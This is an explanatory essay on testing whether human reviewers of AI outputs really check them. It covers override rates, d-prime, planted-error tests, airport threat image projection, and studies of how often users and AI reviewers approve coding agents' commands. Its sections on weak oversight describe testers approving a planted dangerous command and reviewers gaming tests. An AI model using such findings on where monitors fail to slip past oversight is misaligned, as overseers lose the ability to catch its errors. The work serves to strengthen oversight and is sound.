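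The proposal would have required much less than telemetry does. A highlighted passage would have shown the judge's reason without exposing the deliberation behind it, and a defence lawyer could have checked whether the passage supported the search. Utah's system already required a written reason when a judge denied a warrant, so the change would have ended an imbalance like the one Privacy International alleges at the Home Office. Highlighting would not have proved that the judge read the rest, because a judge in a hurry could highlight the first incriminating sentence and miss the paragraph that undermined it.

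## Planted errors and override rates: testing whether the reviewer catches mistakes

In discussing the Utah judges, Burton pointed out that someone who approves a sound application without reading it is right only by chance. One way to find out whether reviewers do this is to check what they do when the output is wrong. The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of outputs that a reviewer rejects or changes. Many organisations already have the records to calculate it.

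### How many overrides to expect

Take again the AI system that errs in 2% of cases and the genuine reviewer who catches 80% of its errors, rejects nothing else and so overrides 1.6% of outputs. If the cases are independent, the chance that this reviewer overrides nothing in n cases is:

P(no overrides) = (1 − 0.016)ⁿ

If an AI system is wrong in 2% of cases and the reviewer catches 80% of those errors, the chance of seeing no overrides in 50 cases is 45%, so an unbroken run of approvals that long is little reason for suspicion. The chance falls below 5% at 186 cases and is about 0.03% at 500, so a reviewer with no overrides in 500 cases almost certainly isn't catching 80% of the errors.

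These results depend heavily on the AI's error rate:

| AI's error rate | Expected override rate | Chance of no overrides in 50 cases | Chance of no overrides in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 45% | 0.03% |
| 0.5% | 0.4% | 82% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 96% | 67% |

An auditor may not know the error rate and may think 2% and 0.1% equally likely. A genuine reviewer would then have about a 34% chance of overriding nothing in 500 cases, while a nominal reviewer who approves everything would certainly override nothing. If the auditor initially saw a 50% chance that the review was genuine, 500 approvals in a row would lower it to about 25%. If the auditor knew that the error rate was 2%, the chance would fall from 50% to about 0.03%.

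Comparing the reviewer's override rate with the system's measured error rate is the right approach, and somebody has to recheck a random sample of outputs to measure the error rate. Ghanem writes that someone who never overrides a machine with a non-zero measured error rate is "not reviewing, whatever the process document says", but this is too strong for short runs or very accurate systems, as the bottom row shows.

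The sample must come from the outputs that this reviewer receives, which may be much worse than the rest. In *Beyond accuracy*, GPT-4o sorted 1,200 UK parliamentary questions by topic, under a rule that would send uncertain answers to a person. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of the answers, depending on how the researchers set up the model. In the main set-up, about 30% of all answers disagreed with human coders, but the published figures imply that about 55% of the flagged ones did. An auditor who expected overrides on 30% of the flagged answers would have set the standard much too low.

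### Why overrides alone can mislead

A reviewer whose manager counts overrides can reject a few outputs at random. Colorado's rules accept a decision that differs from the output as evidence of independent review, but an override is much better evidence if the output was wrong.

Signal detection theory separates the ability to recognise errors from the willingness to reject things. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a paper on human oversight, treats monitoring an AI system as a task of this kind, in which the overseer searches for cues that something is wrong. The theory uses two rates:

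- The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects.
- The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects.

It combines them into a measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal distribution, in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. If a reviewer rejects wrong and correct outputs equally often, the two terms cancel and d′ is 0.

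| Reviewer | H | F | d′ | Override rate if the AI errs in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 5% at random | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 5% |
| Recognises errors, reluctant to reject | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 6.5% |
| Recognises errors, quick to reject | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 21.5% |

The first two reviewers have similar override rates, although the first is guessing. In 1,000 cases, the first rejects 50 outputs, of which one is likely to be wrong, while the second rejects 65, of which 16 are wrong. The last two reviewers are equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but one overrides more than three times as often as the other. Overriding more often might be sensible if a missed error could kill someone and a false alarm wastes five minutes.

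A high d′ is strong evidence that somebody examined the outputs, but a low one may only mean that the errors were too hard to see. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists poor interfaces, too little time and lack of training among the factors that can stop a motivated overseer from noticing a cue. Experienced reviewers miss errors too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Both groups may have studied every image and still been swayed by the suggestions.

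H is also hard to measure from ordinary work. The second reviewer in the table approves 935 of 1,000 outputs, and four of those are wrong. An auditor would have to recheck all 935 to find the four.

### How to plant an error

Planting errors avoids most of that work, because the organisation already knows which outputs are wrong. In the insurance example, it could do so as follows:

1. Staff choose an old claim whose correct outcome several people have confirmed.
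2. They change one thing in the AI's recommendation, such as the date of a payment, so that it now recommends the wrong outcome.
3. The software puts the recommendation in a reviewer's queue, where it looks like any other, and records the decision and the reason.
4. Whatever the reviewer decides, the software stops the decision from taking effect and then tells the reviewer that it was a test.

The reviewer's reason for rejecting a recommendation matters, because a reviewer who rejects it over its tone hasn't found the planted error. Some outputs confirmed to be correct should go through the same process, to measure false alarms.

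The choice of errors largely determines what the test measures. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, describes five ways to corrupt a figure in a financial summary: use the wrong period, give the total for the year so far, take another company's number, swap two digits, or divide the wrong quantity. The reviewer in its test was an AI model that could look up individual lines in the companies' accounts. It caught about a third of the errors when allowed one lookup and all of them when allowed nine. This illustrates that a reviewer can miss an error by running out of checks as well as by misjudging what they saw, though it doesn't measure how well people review.

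Planted deletions may be harder for a reviewer to catch than planted changes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. A human reviewer who reads only an AI summary has the same difficulty noticing what was left out.

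### Thirty years' habit at the X-ray machine

Airports have planted errors in routine work since the 1990s, using a technique called threat image projection. While a security screener examines an X-ray of a passenger's bag, the software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it added the threat. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the added image, since the bag may also contain a real threat. If it didn't, staff search the bag.

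Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) report the largest test of whether these scores are meaningful in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added a threat to 2.9% of the images, and the screeners knew it was monitoring them this way.

The researchers first asked how many tests it takes to tell screeners apart. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between screeners and not from chance, such as getting an easy run of images. A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, describes how reliability grows when a test becomes k times as long:

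new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

About 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 when screeners caught fewer than 90% of them. By the formula, 200 would give about 0.82 and 400 about 0.90. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener. The number needed rose as scores improved and screeners became harder to tell apart. In the last six months, a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 planted threats per screener, more than any screener saw.

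They then compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners found 79% of these items. A screener whose score on planted threats was one standard deviation higher had almost 1.5 times the odds of finding the item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. Scores on planted threats therefore help predict which screeners will find real items. But screeners caught a larger share of planted threats than of smuggled items, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real ones.

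The airport study lacked the data to calculate d′ because the system kept only total counts of the other images that screeners rejected, and many of those rejections were for ordinary reasons such as oversized bottles of liquid.

Planting errors also helps reviewers catch them, because people are worse at finding things that are very rare. If an AI system errs in one case in 1,000 and an organisation plants errors in another 20 of every 1,000, its reviewers will meet about 21 times as many errors as before. Better detection is a good reason to plant errors, but it means the hit rate is measured while the tests are keeping reviewers alert, and it may fall if the tests stop.

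### Approval rates for coding agents

Some of the best recent evidence about AI outputs comes from coding agents, which write and run software and ask the user's permission before certain commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its agent accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic later reported 97%. Anthropic also says the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. They may read plans more carefully, but people also reject plans because they want something different, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone.

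To test whether the approvals reflected real review, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed.

143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers rejected six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

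If the testers rejected harmless commands about as often as ordinary users reject permission requests (3% of the time), their d′ would be about 0.8. That is better than guessing, but far below the 2.5 of the careful reviewers in the table. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was testing a product it wanted to make the default. Even so, a catch rate this low for an obviously dangerous command is hard to explain unless most of the testers weren't reading the requests.

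Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result can't show whether every tester had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing it or whether one in seven read everything and the rest read nothing. Telling these apart would take several tests per person.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate AI agent that reviews requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The reviewer approves about 99% of these requests, yet it denied 90.3% of artificial requests that went dangerously beyond what the user had asked for. Judged by approval rate alone, it looks more like a rubber stamp than Claude Code's users do. The two companies used different tests, so the catch rates aren't directly comparable, but the difference between the reviewer's 90.3% and the users' 13.6% is very large.

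Both companies concluded that asking people to approve every action works badly. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans. Trębacz and colleagues write that users approve commands they don't fully understand because they lack expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both. Neither company presents automated review as a guarantee, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

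Users may also be supervising in ways that approvals don't capture. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for the most experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they watch the work and step in when necessary. They could also be interrupting more because an agent left alone for longer goes wrong more often.

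### How many planted errors are enough

A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted errors has an observed hit rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 68% to 99%. The lower end is the rate at which the reviewer would have a 2.5% chance of catching 18 or more, and the upper end is the rate at which they would have a 2.5% chance of catching 18 or fewer. Catching 90 of 100 narrows the interval to about 82% to 95%. If a reviewer handles 50 outputs a day and 2% of them contain planted errors, 20 tests take four weeks and 100 take 20 weeks.

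Twenty tests are therefore too few to distinguish a good reviewer from an excellent one, but they are plenty to distinguish a reviewer who examines the outputs from one who rejects 5% of them at random. A reviewer rejecting at random has a 1.6% chance of catching four or more of the 20 errors. Misses can be informative after even fewer tests. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors has about a 0.03% chance of missing five in a row. If the errors are so subtle that a careful reviewer catches only 30%, that chance rises to 17%. An organisation should therefore find out how often careful people catch its planted errors before drawing conclusions from anyone's misses.

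Small samples are especially risky when scores are used to discipline reviewers. EU rules require extra training for airport screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. If the pass mark is 16 out of 20 planted errors, a reviewer who catches 85% of them in the long run will still fail about one test in six.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

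In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners judged that 34% of a sample of planted threats had visible flaws, an unrealistic scenario or both. The researchers thought the technique still served its purpose because the other two-thirds looked realistic.

An unrealistically easy test is still useful because failing it is strong evidence against careful review, as with Anthropic's dangerous command, though passing it is only weak evidence that a reviewer would catch a subtle error. The errors that matter in practice are often less obvious. In user studies of people checking an AI agent's work, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that participants missed small errors with large effects. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully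 more accurate, so a reviewer's confidence can't be used in place of a hit rate.

AI systems' own errors may be harder to catch than planted ones because they tend to look plausible. Ghanem proposes a ratio that measures this:

ρ = miss rate on the AI's own errors ÷ miss rate on independently planted errors

If a reviewer misses 10% of the planted errors but 30% of the AI's own, ρ is 3, and the planted errors make the reviewer look much better than they are. To calculate ρ, an organisation needs a collection of the AI's real errors, which it can build from complaints, reversals and rechecked samples. Reusing those errors in future tests makes the tests more realistic, though the collection will still lack errors that nobody has noticed.

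### Reviewers who recognise the tests

Scores at the European airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Reviewers of AI outputs might recognise a test from other clues, such as a claim number from an old series or a customer who doesn't appear in the main database. Colleagues can also warn each other about tests.

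Ghanem recommends keeping test items secret and rotating them. An organisation can also check whether reviewers recognise reused items by comparing their scores on new and reused ones. If reviewers catch 95% of the reused errors but only 70% of equally difficult new ones, they are probably remembering the answers.

Reviewers can know that tests exist without invalidating the tests, as long as they can't tell which outputs are tests. Since any output could be a test, they have to review every one, which is what the organisation wants.

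It is harder to stop reviewers from giving the outputs to another AI system and rejecting whatever it flags. The best system in Litvak's study caught 71 of 100 planted errors, so a reviewer who did this could get a respectable hit rate without reading anything. The organisation would still get many of the benefits of review, but the hit rate would no longer be evidence that a person had considered the outputs. Asking the reviewer to explain a few of the catches soon afterwards would help expose this.

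### Keeping planted errors from doing harm

The ICO's *Human review* guidance lists "mystery shopping exercises", which use deliberately misleading information, as an option for checking that reviewers' input is meaningful. The main danger is that a planted error takes effect. Suppose an organisation plants 2,000 errors a year, reviewers miss 20% of them, and the software fails to stop one missed error in 1,000. About one planted error would then take effect every two and a half years. That may be tolerable for a wrongly addressed letter but not for a wrong dose of medicine. A hospital could instead test its staff on copies of old cases in a separate system, though they would then know they were being tested.

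Tests also take reviewers' time, and a real person may wait longer because a fictional case was ahead of theirs in the queue. Staff who discover secret tests may reasonably feel that their employer has tricked them. Telling staff in advance that tests will happen makes this less likely.

### From general vigilance to one contested decision

A hit rate describes many cases, so it doesn't tell a person challenging a decision whether the reviewer considered theirs. UK regulators appear to want every case reviewed. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, a law firm's note on draft guidance, explains that a human must assess every decision an organisation makes about a person, and that occasional spot checks are not enough.

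A hit rate is some evidence of whether the reviewer considered a typical output. Suppose a reviewer genuinely reviews a share r of outputs, catches a share c of the errors in those, and approves the rest unread. The hit rate is then r × c. Since c can't be more than 1, r must be at least as high as the hit rate. A reviewer with a true hit rate of 90% must therefore review at least 90% of outputs, provided they can't recognise the tests and aren't using another AI system to find the errors.

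But people mostly challenge decisions that they think are wrong. If the reviewer approved a wrong output, the chance that they had genuinely reviewed it is:

P(reviewed | error missed) = r × (1 − c) ÷ (1 − r × c)

| Share of outputs reviewed (r) | Share of errors caught when reviewing (c) | Hit rate | Chance that a missed error was reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 49% |
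| 90% | 100% | 90% | 0% |

All three reviewers have the same excellent score, but the first considered the contested case and made a mistake, while the third never looked at it. If the only record is whether they caught each planted error, no number of planted errors can distinguish them.

Tests close in time to the contested decision are more relevant than a yearly average, because attention varies within a single shift. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which airport screeners with a high workload began to miss more planted threats after ten minutes. Anthropic's testers also got much worse over a session. Catching a planted error at 4:50 pm is better evidence about a reviewer's decision at 5 pm than their average score for the year, although a reviewer can still skip one file and read the files before and after it.

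The log for the contested case can be better evidence than test scores of whether the reviewer skipped the check or looked and made a mistake. An insurance reviewer who never opened the payment history probably skipped the check, even if they scored well on the tests. If they scrolled to the February payment, it is more likely that they looked and made a mistake.
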